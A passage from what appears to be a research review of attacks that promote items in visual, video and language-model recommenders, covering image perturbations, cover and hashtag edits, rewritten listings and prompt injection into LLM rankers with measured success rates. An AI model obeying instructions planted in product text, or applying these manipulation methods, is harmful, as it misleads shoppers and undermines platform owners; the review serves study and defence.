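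The outsiders did much worse against the other recommenders. On both data sets, items ranked by AlexRank or VBPR still reached fewer top-five lists after the semantic attack than random placement would have given them. Of these two recommenders, the expert attack exceeded the random rate only with VBPR, and only on Amazon, where it raised the hit rate almost ninefold. The attacks multiplied some other hit rates too, but cold items start with such low rates that several times the original can still be very low.

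On Tradesy some attacks backfired. The semantic attack, which pasted the grey coat into the photograph, lowered the HR@5 with DVBPR from 0.0011 to 0.0005, or from about 37 users to 17, and reduced AlexRank's to 0.0000. The expert attack also slightly reduced the hit rate with AlexRank. All three drops were statistically significant at the 1% level. Liu and Larson write that semantic images can effectively attack any recommender that uses visual features. The same picture can be submitted to any of them without adaptation, but in these tests it raised the hit rate with some recommenders and lowered it with others.

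#### Higher scores without higher ranks

Two attacks with similar prediction shifts can have very different hit rates. With AlexRank on Amazon, the insider attack raised the average score by 16.13 and the expert attack by 15.94, a difference of about 1%, but the insider attack's hit rate was 230 times the expert attack's. Scores near the top of AlexRank's lists may be so close together that a small shortfall keeps an item out, though Liu and Larson do not examine this.

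The opposite happened with VBPR on Tradesy. The insider attack lowered the average score by 0.79 but raised the hit rate from 0.0022 to 0.0783. Items can rank higher even when their average score falls, but the drop is strange because the insider's search against VBPR was supposed to maximise the sum of the same scores that the prediction shift averages. This suggests that the search did not work as intended, and that 0.0783 may understate what an insider could do to VBPR.

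#### The grey coat

Liu and Larson attribute part of the poor results on Tradesy to the hook, a grey coat that had the most interactions in the training data but a rather low HR@5. An item that comes to resemble the coat can't rank much higher than the coat does.

A product's popularity is therefore an unreliable guide to its value as a hook. That value depends on how highly the ranker scores the product's image for many users, which a merchant cannot look up. Liu and Larson suggest using sales figures and advertisements to find a hook, but these show only how popular a product is.

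The experiments used only one hook per data set, so they can't separate the effect of the hook from that of the site. Jeans might have worked on Tradesy, and a different coat might have failed on Amazon. A merchant with several listings could try a different hook for each and keep the ones that worked, which would make the outsiders' attacks more dangerous than the Tradesy results suggest. The merchant would need some feedback about rank, such as a count of how often each listing appeared.

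### Smaller perturbations and shorter embeddings

Liu and Larson repeated the insider and expert attacks with smaller perturbations on 100 of the cold items. The results for the Amazon data were as follows.

| HR@5 on Amazon, 100 items | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank, insider | 0.7856 | 0.8180 | 0.8258 | 0.8297 |
| VBPR, insider | 0.2932 | 0.3159 | 0.3498 | 0.3599 |
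| DVBPR, insider | 0.0049 | 0.0391 | 0.3706 | 0.7039 |
| AlexRank, expert | 0.0036 | 0.0035 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| VBPR, expert | 0.0008 | 0.0075 | 0.0135 | 0.0167 |
| DVBPR, expert | 0.0021 | 0.0088 | 0.0313 | 0.0554 |

Against AlexRank, the insider achieves about 95% of the full effect with an ε of 4, and the changes are hard to see at that size. DVBPR is far more sensitive to perturbation size. Its hit rate at an ε of 4 is less than a hundredth of its rate at 32, and on Tradesy the insider's smallest perturbation didn't help.

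Liu and Larson conclude that an attacker does not need a large perturbation in most cases. That holds for an insider who attacks AlexRank or VBPR, but the expert's results support it less well. At an ε of 4, the expert attack leaves the items below the random rate of 0.0050 with all three recommenders, and below their starting point of 0.0018 with VBPR. The expert's large gains, which are against DVBPR, come mostly from an ε of 16 or 32. An outsider who wanted to keep the photograph looking untouched gained very little in these tests.

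Liu and Larson acknowledge that visible noise might also lead users to avoid a product because its picture looks poor, which would force attackers back to weaker perturbations. They counted places in recommendation lists, not clicks or sales, so the hit rates at an ε of 32 could overstate the commercial benefit. The semantic attack avoids this trade-off because it adds no noise, and a merchant can make the composite as attractive as any other advertisement.

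Systems with shorter embeddings also tended to be more vulnerable. Liu and Larson varied the length from 10 to 100 numbers in DVBPR and from 20 to 100 in VBPR, and gave the attacker the same number of steps each time. An owner who shortens embeddings to save storage might therefore unknowingly make manipulation easier.

Liu and Larson do not explain the effect, but a likely reason is that users' embeddings can differ in fewer ways when they are short. With only two numbers per user, many users' embeddings point in roughly the same direction, so one shift of an item's embedding can raise its score for all of them. With 100 numbers, a shift that raises the score for one group is more likely to leave it almost unchanged for another. However, Liu and Larson kept the attack's settings fixed. Settings that suit a short embedding may suit a long one less well, so retuning the attack might reduce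 the difference.

### Fooling a classifier instead of the ranker

Earlier research had approached the problem through image classification. In *TAaMR*, Di Noia, Malitesta and Merra (2020) perturbed photographs from a category that a recommender rarely showed, such as socks, until a classifier labelled them as a more popular category, such as running shoes. They used two standard methods, FGSM, which changes the image in a single step, and PGD, which takes many small steps. Tests on VBPR and a related recommender showed that the false category could change the recommendation lists, although the pictures looked much the same to people.

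The method works because the recommender takes its image features from the same network that the classifier uses. But a different label doesn't guarantee a better rank. A perturbation can move a sock just across the classifier's boundary for running shoes without bringing it near any running shoe that sells well. A popular category also contains plenty of items that few people want. Liu and Larson therefore targeted the embeddings that the ranker uses to compute its scores.

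To compare the approaches, they perturbed their own cold items so that AlexNet would assign them to the category with the most interactions, which was "jersey, T-shirt" for Amazon and "suit" for Tradesy. HR@5 fell in seven of twelve combinations of method, recommender and data set. The largest rise was 0.0183, or about 620 additional users, with FGSM against VBPR on Tradesy.

Liu and Larson conclude that their attacks pose a greater threat. The insider attack clearly does, as it raised the hit rate by at least 0.0761 in every case. The evidence for the expert attack is weaker. It raised the hit rate by only 0.0026 against VBPR on Tradesy, a seventh of FGSM's gain, and by 0.0025 against AlexRank on Amazon, where PGD gained 0.0100. The expert attack was far ahead only against DVBPR on both data sets and, by a smaller margin, against VBPR on Amazon.

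The comparison for DVBPR is also uneven. Liu and Larson made the misclassified images with AlexNet, whose architecture differs from that of DVBPR's encoder, and they attribute the images' small effect to this difference. The expert used DVBPR's own encoder, so some of the expert's advantage may come from having the right network rather than from targeting embeddings instead of labels.

Liu and Larson also rate the attackers' knowledge unevenly. They count Di Noia and colleagues' method as an insider attack because it uses the training data to find the most popular category. But an outsider could probably guess that T-shirts are popular in a men's clothing shop, just as Liu and Larson expect the expert to guess that Levi's jeans are. If so, misclassification requires no more knowledge than the expert attack does.

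*Adversarial Machine Learning in Recommender Systems* (Merra, 2021) gives better support for aiming at embeddings. Merra, who co-authored the misclassification method, tested it on more recommenders and recorded both how often the classifier was wrong and how far the image features moved. The effect on recommendations depended more on how far the features moved than on the classifier's errors. An image could fool the classifier and still have little effect on the ranking if its features had barely changed.

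Merra's tests also show that misclassification can be powerful under other conditions. He perturbed the images of a whole product category before the recommender was trained on them, then measured how many products from that category appeared in users' top 20. With VBPR on Tradesy, PGD raised the average from 0.42 to 1.31 per list. With DVBPR, every attack he tried lowered the average on the Amazon men's data, but one method raised it by about 16% on the women's data. These results are compatible with Liu and Larson's weak ones, because a merchant who can alter only one cold item after training has much less influence than someone who can alter a whole category beforehand.

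### The age of the encoders

All these image networks are old. AlexNet dates from 2012, and the architecture behind DVBPR's encoder from 2014. Platforms have since adopted the vision-language encoders that Wang and colleagues describe, so the exact hit rates in Liu and Larson's study are a poor guide to those in a present-day shop. Later researchers have therefore had to test newer encoders separately.

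It is unclear whether a better encoder than AlexNet would make the attack harder or easier. AlexNet's features change a lot under perturbations that people can hardly see, and a better encoder's features might change less. It might also distinguish the shoes being sold from the jeans shown with them. On the other hand, an encoder that has learned to relate images to words could respond to the caption "match your jeans" as well as to the jeans, giving the merchant another way to influence the embedding.

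Other findings in the study depend less on the encoder. Any recommender that ranks cold items by their images gives a merchant some influence over the score, and an attacker with access to the model's internals can compute how to use it. Whether outsiders can do the same is less certain, since the expert needed the right encoder and a good hook to have much effect. *AUV-Fusion* (2025) tries to remove the need for the right encoder. It describes an attack on cold items by a merchant who knows neither the recommender nor its encoder, but who needs a record of what a sample of the recommender's users have interacted with.

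## Image and video edits that work without access to the system

A merchant or video creator usually can't see a platform's user embeddings and may not know which encoder it uses. The platform also compresses and resizes uploads, which can erase small changes to the pixels. Researchers have studied attacks by such outsiders since 2020, first with product photographs and more recently with short videos. In the photograph attacks, they have mostly dealt with the hidden model and done little about compression.

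### Learning from the rankings

*A Black-Box Attack Model for Visually-Aware Recommender Systems*, by Rami Cohen and colleagues, describes a merchant who uploads slightly different versions of a photograph and observes how each ranks. The merchant doesn't know how the recommender computes its scores, but does know its image encoder, as Liu and Larson's expert does.

With a copy of the encoder, the merchant can calculate how each pixel affects the image's features, but still has to estimate how those features affect the score. Suppose an image has only two features, a and b. One altered version raises a by 0.01, and the score rises by 0.02, so a full unit of a adds 2 to the score. Another version raises a by 0.01 and b by 0.02, and the score rises by 0.04. Feature a accounts for half of that rise, so a full unit of b adds 1. These two weights are the user embedding, (2, 1), which the merchant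 has recovered without access to the system.

The encoder in the experiments produces 2,048 features, so an exact solution would require 2,048 altered images. Cohen and colleagues used 32 at a time and chose the smallest set of values that fitted the observations. Using all 2,048 made the attack fail, because the estimate then fitted the peculiarities of those images. After each estimate, the program changes every colour value by at most one step in the direction that should raise the score. Twenty rounds require 640 uploads. If the merchant can see only ranks, the program treats equal differences in rank as equal differences in score.

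The table gives HR@20 for 100 random user-item pairs. The recommender, VBPR, ranked each item against the whole catalogue of 455,412 clothing items or 224,852 electronics items.

| What the merchant can see | Clothing | Electronics |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internals | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Scores | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| The full ranking | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| The top 1% of the ranking | 0.23 | 0.50 |

The attack worked nearly as well with ranks as with scores. It also worked on electronics, where images improve the recommender's accuracy by only 2%. Cohen and colleagues do not explain why it helped the attacker there to see less of the ranking.

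These hit rates assume that the merchant knows the target user's complete history and can create an account that copies it. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Item Promotion on Visually-Aware Recommender Systems by Guided Diffusion* that a merchant is unlikely to know that history. Their objection applies to the figures in the table but not to another version of the attack, which targets the general population through 200 mock users with one random item each. When the merchant could see only the top 1% of the ranking, that version put the item in the top 20 for about 1.6% of users, or some 2,000 of the 127,055 in the clothing data. The merchant uses the mock users to observe the ranking, not to promote the item, but still has to create them, and the system's owner might notice 200 new accounts or hundreds of changes to one photograph.

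Cohen and colleagues also tried replacing an item's photograph with that of the most popular item in its category. Items moved up by thousands of places on average, but the catalogue was so large that this wasn't enough to reach the top, and their hit rates stayed close to zero. This supports the earlier finding that a popular product can make a poor hook.

### Borrowed styles and generated images

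Later researchers tried to make the altered photographs look more natural. In 2024 Yang and colleagues proposed SPAF, which transfers the visual style of popular items to the merchant's photograph and is meant to work across different recommenders. *AUV-Fusion*, by Hai Ling and colleagues, tested SPAF on VBPR with the Amazon men's clothing data and reports an HR@5 of 0.0024, or about 83 users. HR@5 was 0.0029 when they prepared the attack on Tradesy data instead. A merchant may therefore not need data from the target site to use SPAF, although the effect was small in both cases.

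Chen and colleagues used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps. Their attack, IPDGI, first groups items by how their photographs look and takes the most popular item in the target's group as the hook. Because the two items already look alike, a slight perturbation can make the target's features resemble the hook's. IPDGI then mixes this perturbation into the noise that the diffusion model adds to the target's photograph. As the model removes the noise, guided by the original picture, it restores a normal appearance but keeps much of the perturbation's effect on the features.

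Chen and colleagues tested IPDGI on Amazon's beauty and baby products with three recommenders and found that it promoted items better than earlier attacks on the ranker and produced cleaner images. However, the merchant must again know the encoder, which is a strong assumption for a recommender such as DVBPR.

### Images guided by other people's purchases

To use *AUV-Fusion*, a merchant needs the interaction records of 10% of the platform's users and the images of the items in those records, but doesn't create any fake users. A program builds embeddings of the observed users from what they bought and how those items look, and a small network turns these embeddings into a perturbation. The program adds the perturbation to a compressed version of the photograph, a block of 3,136 numbers, and a diffusion model produces the new image from the result. During training, the network learns to keep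 the new image similar to the original while moving its features towards the users' embeddings. These features come from an ordinary public encoder instead of the platform's own.

On the Amazon data, the attack had an HR@5 of 0.0205 against VBPR, which puts an item in the top five for about 700 users. Against DVBPR, the rate was only 0.0011, or 37 users. That is close to the rate for Liu and Larson's cold items with unmanipulated photographs, although the two studies used different items. Ling and colleagues list hit rates only for attacked images, so it is hard to tell how much the attack contributed. They also drew their targets from the ten items with the fewest interactions on each site, compared with Liu and Larson's 1,000.

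Two of Ling and colleagues' results suggest that real preferences contribute less to the attack's success than the researchers claim. When they trained the attack on Tradesy's users and applied it to Amazon, it kept 92% of its HR@5 with VBPR, so the tastes of Amazon's customers added little. When they switched off the perturbation, so that the photograph apparently just passed through the image generator, the HR@5 was still 0.0082, more than three times SPAF's. Much of the gain may come from the way the generator redraws a photograph, regardless of users' preferences.

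### What compression does to a perturbation

Before showing a creator's file, video platforms normally convert it to a standard format, resize it and often crop it to fit a phone. Formats such as H.264 for video and JPEG for pictures save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and a small perturbation consists largely of such detail. Resizing then blends neighbouring pixels and disturbs whatever pattern is left.

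Wang and colleagues used a simulation to measure how much processing weakens a white-box pixel attack on a model that uses SigLIP, a vision-language encoder. They tested 60 videos, each aimed at two audiences. Before processing, the altered cover put a video in the top 500 for 91.5% of the target users. After processing, that figure fell to 0.6%, below the 1.5% for unedited videos in their main experiment.

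On platforms that compress uploads heavily, the photograph attacks may therefore achieve lower hit rates than those reported. Compression would probably also interfere with Cohen and colleagues' method, which compares tiny differences between images. If the platform compresses each version of an image, the features it extracts will no longer match the ones the merchant calculated. A shop that compresses product photographs lightly might damage the perturbations less than a video platform would. An attacker can also allow for compression while searching for a perturbation, which might help more of it survive.

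### Edits that an ordinary creator can make

Wang and colleagues built their own attack, REAP, from changes that survive processing because anyone can see them. It edits only a new video's packaging. An edit can combine any of the following:

- a caption of two to five words across the cover, between 8% and 22% of the cover's height
- a sticker cut from a cover that is popular with the target audience
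- a change of colours towards those of such a cover
- a crop of up to 15% on each side
- three extra hashtags in the title

For each audience, a language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, generates about 280 candidate captions from the titles popular with that audience. The hashtags come from a list of 20 words typical of those titles. In one example, REAP targeted a cooking video at people who watch gaming videos. Adding a caption and three hashtags raised the video's rank among them by 43 percentile points.

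A caption on the cover can influence the ranking model in two ways. The encoder processes the cover as an image, and other vision-language encoders such as CLIP respond to written words in a picture much as they do to the things the words name. Separate software also reads the caption and passes it to the model as text. The hashtags can also influence the model through the title.

#### The simulated platform and the search

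Each edited cover passes through a simulated platform that compresses it with H.264, resizes it to a width of 540 to 1,080 pixels, crops it to a phone's proportions half the time and saves it as a JPEG. The compression strength varies at random because a creator can't know exactly what a platform will do.

REAP measures success by rank. If ρ(u, i) is the position of video i for user u as a percentage of the catalogue, with low values near the top, the gain from an edit a is

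G = average over users u and processing draws T of [ρ(u, i) − ρ(u, T(a(i)))]

Here a(i) is the edited video and T(a(i)) is the same video after processing. The main data set, MicroLens-100K, has 19,738 videos, so a gain of 32 points is about 6,300 places.

The search starts with 120 random combinations of edits. REAP processes each one four times and averages its gain over 500 stand-in users from the target audience. It keeps the best combination and uses another 80 trials to adjust details such as the caption's position, size and colour. These trials use CMA-ES, a method that tries small batches of variations and moves towards the ones that did best. Wang and colleagues then measure the finished edit on 1,000 other users from the same audience, with new random processing, so a good result can't come from fitting the stand-in users alone.

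Much of the gain comes from trying many combinations rather than from the fine adjustments. With SigLIP, the best of the 120 random combinations gained 28.4 points, and the adjustments raised this to 32.0.

### How far the videos rose

Wang and colleagues attacked 300 cold videos on minor topics, aiming each one at fans of games, fans of anime, and fans of film and television. They tested a model using CLIP, a model using SigLIP, and a hybrid that adds a learned embedding for each established video. Reach again means the number of places in the top 500.

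| | CLIP | SigLIP | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from REAP, in percentile points | 34.3 | 32.0 | 19.3 |
| Gain with random words | 26.3 | 25.7 | 12.2 |
| Gain among users outside the target audiences | 26.2 | 25.6 | 9.3 |
| Reach before and after REAP | 1.1% → 17.0% | 1.5% → 15.2% | 1.7% → 7.9% |

With SigLIP, the average video went from being in the top 500 for about 15 of the 1,000 test users to being there for about 152. Another SigLIP model, which uses frames from the video as well as the packaging, was nearly as vulnerable, with an average gain of 29.2 points. Gains varied widely between videos. Against this model, 69% of the combinations of video and audience gained more than 20 points, and the largest gain was 78.

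The hybrid was harder to manipulate, perhaps because its established videos get part of their score from learned embeddings, as established items do in VBPR.

Attacks aimed at unrelated audiences also have more room to raise a video's rank. A cooking video will usually sit far down a gaming fan's ranking, where it can climb thousands of places, while a video already in the top 10% can gain at most 10 percentile points. The figures therefore show how far packaging can push a video towards people who would not normally see it. A creator seeking more viewers who already like that kind of video can expect a smaller gain.

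In a smaller trial of individual edits, text on the cover and hashtags were the most effective. Each gained 15 to 20 points, and together they gained about 30. Ordinary image enhancement gained nothing.

### Random words work almost as well

Wang and colleagues tested how much of REAP's gain comes from the meaning of the captions and hashtags, which might make a cooking video look like a gaming video to the model. They repeated the search with random words from video titles instead, and the edits still gained 25.7 points with SigLIP, or 80% of REAP's 32.0. The share was 77% with CLIP and 63% with the hybrid. Choosing words for the audience therefore adds only 6 to 8 points.

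The gains outside the target audiences are further evidence of this. With SigLIP, an edit aimed at one of the three audiences raised a video by 25.6 points among people in none of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the search mostly finds visible edits that the model scores too highly in general, rather than edits that appeal to a particular group. This may be because many users' embeddings point partly in the same direction, as suggested above for short embeddings.

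The control replaces only the words, so stickers and colours taken from popular covers may still contribute to its gain. Wang and colleagues also report reach only for the full attack. Similar average climbs can put very different numbers of items near the top, as the gap between prediction shift and hit rate showed for product images. The 6.3 points that come from meaning with SigLIP could therefore matter more for reach than for the average.

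Visible text does not always raise a video's rank. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues simulated an honest creator who repeats a video's title on its cover. With SigLIP, this lowered the video's rank by 8.5 points among people who had commented on it. A creator who adds a caption without testing it could lose places, so the model's errors are useful mainly to someone who can search for them.

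### Searching without feedback from the platform

Wang and colleagues deliberately made this search easy by giving REAP exact ranks after every trial. A real creator sees view counts instead, which arrive slowly and also depend on the subject, the time of day and luck. The video also stops being a cold-start item once viewers start to respond.

Testing edits on a surrogate, a separate model that stands in for the target, removes the need for this feedback. When Wang and colleagues chose the edit this way, it still gained 24.0 points on the target model, three quarters of the 32.0 gained with direct access. This is consistent with the random-word control, since two models trained in similar ways may over-reward similar edits. How well the method would work against a real platform depends on how closely the creator's surrogate resembles the platform's model. Few individual creators could build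 a surrogate, but an agency that packages videos for many clients could spread the cost and reuse what it learned.

REAP was about as effective on a second data set, ShortVideo, which has 8,779 videos from a different platform. It gained 31.1 points there with CLIP and 31.6 with SigLIP, so the basic effect is not limited to MicroLens. However, Wang and colleagues report the random-word control and the gains among other users only for MicroLens, so the evidence that most of the gain is general comes only from that data set.

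Both data sets are offline records, and MicroLens uses comments as a proxy for viewers' interest. No people judged the edited covers. Ordinary software can make all the edits, but creators might not want to publish them, and viewers might not click on a cooking video with a gaming caption. If viewers skipped it, the platform could soon lower the video's rank.

Wang and colleagues' experiment also leaves out the last stages of a typical recommender, including the second-stage ranker. A place in the top 500 is roughly what a video needs to pass candidate selection, a stage that Liu and Larson's cold items skipped. If a platform's ranker uses the same cover and title, the edit may help the video again, but a ranker that relies more on viewers' behaviour could remove much of the advantage.

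## Item text designed for the language models that read it

Compression can damage a doctored photograph, but a platform normally stores a title or description as the seller typed it. Language models now read much of this text. In some recommenders, the model turns the text into an embedding or a score, as an image encoder does with a photograph. In others, the listings are part of the model's prompt, the text that tells it what to do, and the model writes a ranking or a recommendation. A seller can try to reword a listing to make it rank higher in either kind of system. When the listing is part of the prompt, the seller can also use it to tell the model which product to choose.

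### Rewording within limits

A rewritten listing has to raise the item's rank and still read like ordinary copy. Nazary, Deldjoo and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems*, express this as an optimisation problem. If T is the original text of item i and T′ is the rewritten text, the seller tries to

maximise over T′: exposure(i, T′) − exposure(i, T)

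subject to: tokens changed ≤ δ × length of T, and similarity(T, T′) ≥ σ

Nazary and colleagues give 10% as an example of δ, the share of tokens (words or parts of words) that may be changed, so a seller could change up to ten tokens in a description of 100. Their example of σ, the similarity threshold, is 0.80. They measure similarity by comparing embeddings of the original and edited texts, and identical texts score 1.

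The two limits restrict changes to text as the bound ε restricts changes to images, and they have a similar weakness. Neither depends on whether the new text is true. Changing a lamp's stated battery life from 5 hours to 15 alters a single token and probably hardly moves the embedding, but it makes the description false. An honest seller who replaces a careless description with a good one could easily exceed both limits.

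### The first rewriting studies

Two studies from 2024 showed that rewording can work. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited the titles of Amazon beauty products, toys and sports goods without retraining the recommender. They attacked four recommenders and give the fullest results for RecFormer, which represents a user's history as a list of item titles. They measured exposure as the share of users whose top 50 recommendations include the item.

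TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms and queries the recommender to see which replacements help, was the most effective method on beauty products. It raised average exposure from 0.46% to 2.84% of users and needed about 104 queries per title. Across the three data sets, TextFooler and three other methods that swap words, introduce typing errors or insert punctuation raised exposure by 183% to 520%.

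Titles written to appeal to people did much worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked ChatGPT for more attractive titles, exposure in RecFormer rose by only between 4% and 27%. Adding words such as "great" and "best" left exposure unchanged for toys and lowered it by about 15% for the other two groups. As with the random captions that promoted videos in the previous section, most of the gain came from searching for the model's errors.

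The search needs either repeated access to the recommender or a good surrogate for it. Zhang and colleagues found that edits carried over only between recommenders built on the same language model. Titles prepared on TALLRec also did better on CoLLM, since both use LLaMA. On RecFormer, which has a different base, the same titles cut the exposure of beauty products from 0.14% to 0.04%. A seller who guesses the wrong model can therefore lose exposure by editing a title.

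Oh, Verma and Kumar (2024), in *Adversarial Text Rewriting for Text-aware Recommender Systems*, rewrote whole descriptions instead of single words. They first trained a small language model on product descriptions from the same shop so that it would write in the right style. They then continued the training with a second goal, which was to reduce

sum over users u and target items i of max(highest score of any item for u − s(u, i) + 0.01, 0)

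If a user's top book scores 4.50 and the target book scores 4.20, that pair adds 0.31 to the sum. Once the target reaches 4.51, the pair adds nothing, so the training concentrates on users for whom the book is still lower down. In Liu and Larson's insider attack on VBPR, by contrast, raising a score improves the objective even if the item is already first.

Oh and colleagues tested the method on an Amazon data set of about 10,000 books and 28,000 users, targeting a random 1% of the books. In the black-box version, the attacker trains a surrogate model to reproduce the recommender's scores, though a real seller would rarely see those scores. The table compares the black-box and white-box versions with simply asking GPT-4 to rewrite the description.

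| Average rank of the target books | Original text | GPT-4 rewrite | Black-box attack | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 542.5 | 579.4 | 385.0 | 366.0 |
| UniSRec | 552.1 | 522.8 | 456.5 | 394.8 |
| AMR | 549.0 | 542.6 | 529.2 | 497.1 |
| FDSA | 550.4 | 549.7 | 540.1 | 514.7 |

On HybridMF, the white-box attack also made the target books appear in users' top 20 about five times as often. On AMR, the books rose by about 52 places on average but appeared in the top 20 slightly less often than before. Oh and colleagues suggest that AMR resisted because it is trained partly on deliberately disturbed text features, and that FDSA relies more on embeddings learned from interactions than on text. The fluent GPT-4 rewrite again had little effect, and on HybridMF it lowered the books' rankings.

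Oh and colleagues removed books with few interactions, so the study does not show whether rewriting would move a cold item further.

Five people judged how realistic the rewritten descriptions were, each comparing 20 sets of an original, the attack's version and a version by an older language model, GPT-2. They picked the attack's version 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times, which leaves up to 59 of the 100 comparisons for the original. The attack's text was often plausible but not as realistic as the originals.

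Some rewrites also invented facts about the product. Oh and colleagues consider this less relevant in an attack because the attacker mainly wants to promote the item. However, a buyer who finds that a book's plot differs from its description can complain, which gives the platform a kind of evidence it rarely gets from manipulative photographs.

### Recommenders that retrieve before they generate

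Many newer systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever selects items whose text is similar to the user's profile, and a language model then reads those texts and writes the recommendations. Nazary and colleagues tested rewritten film descriptions in such a system, using a small MovieLens data set. The retriever picked 50 films, and the final list had 20.

The attacker asks a language model to add emotional words, borrow phrases from five popular films, or do both. The system was run once with OpenAI's models and once with Sentence Transformers, a family of openly available text encoders. The table shows the results for unpopular films that the attacker tried to promote. A lower rank is better for the attacker.

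| Average rank | Original | Emotional words | Borrowed phrases | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, retrieval | 31.53 | 28.65 | 28.54 | 25.16 |
| OpenAI, final list | 7.00 | 8.25 | 6.67 | 4.67 |
| Sentence Transformers, retrieval | 21.01 | 33.00 | 29.23 | 32.16 |
| Sentence Transformers, final list | 5.27 | 8.00 | 6.40 | 7.50 |

Nazary and colleagues conclude that small rewrites are demonstrably effective, but their results support this only for the OpenAI version. Across both of their ways of describing users, the rewrites improved the films' rank in eight of nine comparisons with OpenAI and worsened it in eight of nine with Sentence Transformers. Some of the Sentence Transformers averages are round numbers such as 3.00 and 1.00, which suggests that very few of the target films reached the final list.

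The 10% limit is also looser in practice than in the formula, because it is given as an instruction to the language model that rewrites the text. In one published example, a description grows from 11 words to 25. Another rewritten description names a different film, which a person checking the catalogue would probably notice.

### An attack that does not know the prompt

Earlier attacks on language-model recommenders often assumed that the attacker could read the system's prompt or obtain the model. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes neither. Its attacker sees 20% of the platform's interactions, can send the recommender a limited number of queries and can register fake users.

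The attack starts by guessing the recommender's prompt. GPT-4o is given sequences of items that real users chose and proposes instructions that might have produced the next choice. A program scores each candidate instruction by how well a surrogate recommender predicts real choices when using it. The program keeps the best candidate, combines the top two, rewords others and repeats until the score stops improving. The surrogate is also trained on altered sequences that the attacker has submitted to the real recommender.

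GPT-4o then analyzes the titles of popular items and of less popular items that the surrogate still recommends often. It rewrites the target's title in the same style but keeps the product's name. The program accepts a rewrite if its embedding has a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original's and the two titles share enough words. The shared words must make up at least 70% of the distinct words in the two titles for beauty products, and at least 30% for books and games, whose titles are shorter.

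The published example, a rewritten title for an eyebrow pencil, does not appear to meet this standard. The old and new titles together contain about twelve distinct words and share about five of them, or roughly 40%. The method returns its best attempt when no rewrite passes, which may explain the result. The new title is still easier to read than those from the 2024 methods. TextFooler, for instance, replaced the pencil's brand name with "color".

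Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on five very unpopular items from each of three data sets.

| | Users | Fake users added | HR@50 before | HR@50 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon beauty products | 40,226 | about 805 | 0.0317% | 0.0927% |
| Goodreads books | 6,031 | about 121 | 0 | 0.0657% |
| Steam games | 29,876 | about 598 | 0.0843% | 0.1635% |

The attack reaches few users, although the relative increases are large. On the beauty data, the hit rate rises from the equivalent of about 13 users to about 37 after the attacker creates some 805 accounts. HR@10 on the same data rises from the equivalent of about 4 users to 16. On Goodreads, the full attack reaches the top 50 of about 4 users, and a much simpler method that only inserts punctuation into titles does equally well.

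The fake users make it hard to tell how much the new titles contribute. Zhao and colleagues show the titles' effect without fake users only in a chart, where the hit rates are above zero. The unaltered beauty products and games also had hit rates above zero, so the chart is weak evidence that the titles made a difference.

The attack may also depend more on knowledge of the model than its description suggests. The surrogate, with one billion parameters, and the recommender under attack, with three billion, both come from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. Zhang and colleagues found that edits transferred only between recommenders with the same base model, so the attack also needs testing with a surrogate from another family.

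### Instructions and persuasion

Language models can also rank items without special training. The owner gives the model a request and a list of product descriptions and asks for the best matches in order. Shopping assistants use this ability to answer customers in conversation. Amazon reports that customers who use its assistant, Rufus, are over 60% more likely to complete a purchase, although these customers may already be closer to buying.

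The model receives the owner's instructions and the sellers' descriptions as one stream of text. A seller can exploit this by putting an instruction to the model in a product description, an attack called prompt injection. A shopper who saw the instruction would recognise that it had nothing to do with the product.

Persuasive copy describes the product in ways that tend to make the model favour it, for instance with quotations, figures or confident claims, but contains no instructions. Its writers call this generative engine optimisation (GEO), by analogy with search engine optimisation. Such sentences could appear in any catalogue, so a rule against them would be much harder to write than a rule against instructions to the model.

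### How often instructions succeed

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, measured how often an injected instruction changes a model's choice. They used passages from web search rather than product listings. In each trial, the model ranked the unaltered passages, then ranked them again after Yin and colleagues added an instruction to one that it had not put first. Some instructions told the model outright to choose the passage, while others redefined what counted as relevant.

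The table shows the share of trials in which the passage came first, with the instruction at its end.

| Model | Direct instruction, choice of two | Redefined relevance, list of four |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4% | No valid rankings |

Larger models were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better, wherever the instructions appear. One exception was the smallest Qwen3 model, which followed the direct instruction in 99.9% of choices between two passages. Attacks also tended to work better on data sets with short passages, where the instruction makes up more of the text. Passages in the most vulnerable data set averaged about 50 words, a plausible length for a product listing.

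Flan-T5 was the clear exception. It has a separate encoder that processes the whole input in both directions before the model writes anything, and Yin and colleagues think this may explain its resistance. It was only a little less accurate than the best model in their ranking test. On a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1, Flan-T5-XL scored 0.69 on unaltered passages and the best model scored 0.75. But Flan-T5-XL could not produce a valid ordered list from the standard prompt, so an owner would need to have it compare a few items at a time.

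In a harsher test, Yin and colleagues put an instruction in every irrelevant passage among the 100 candidates for each search. Llama-3.3-70B's ranking score fell from 0.73 to as low as 0.07, while Flan-T5's barely changed. The test simulates a market in which every seller with an unsuitable product cheats, so it doesn't show how much one dishonest seller could gain.

### Persuasive copy on a common scale

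Researchers have usually tested each way of promoting a product on their own data and with their own prompt, which makes the reported gains hard to compare. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, ran 15 methods on the same 729 items, mostly products, in lists of up to ten. They shuffled each list into ten different orders and took the item's median rank, since a language model's ranking depends partly on the order in which it receives the items. Their measure is

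gain = (rank before − rank after) / (number of items − 1)

An item that moves from seventh to fourth in a list of ten gains 3/9, or 0.33, and one that moves from last to first gains 1.

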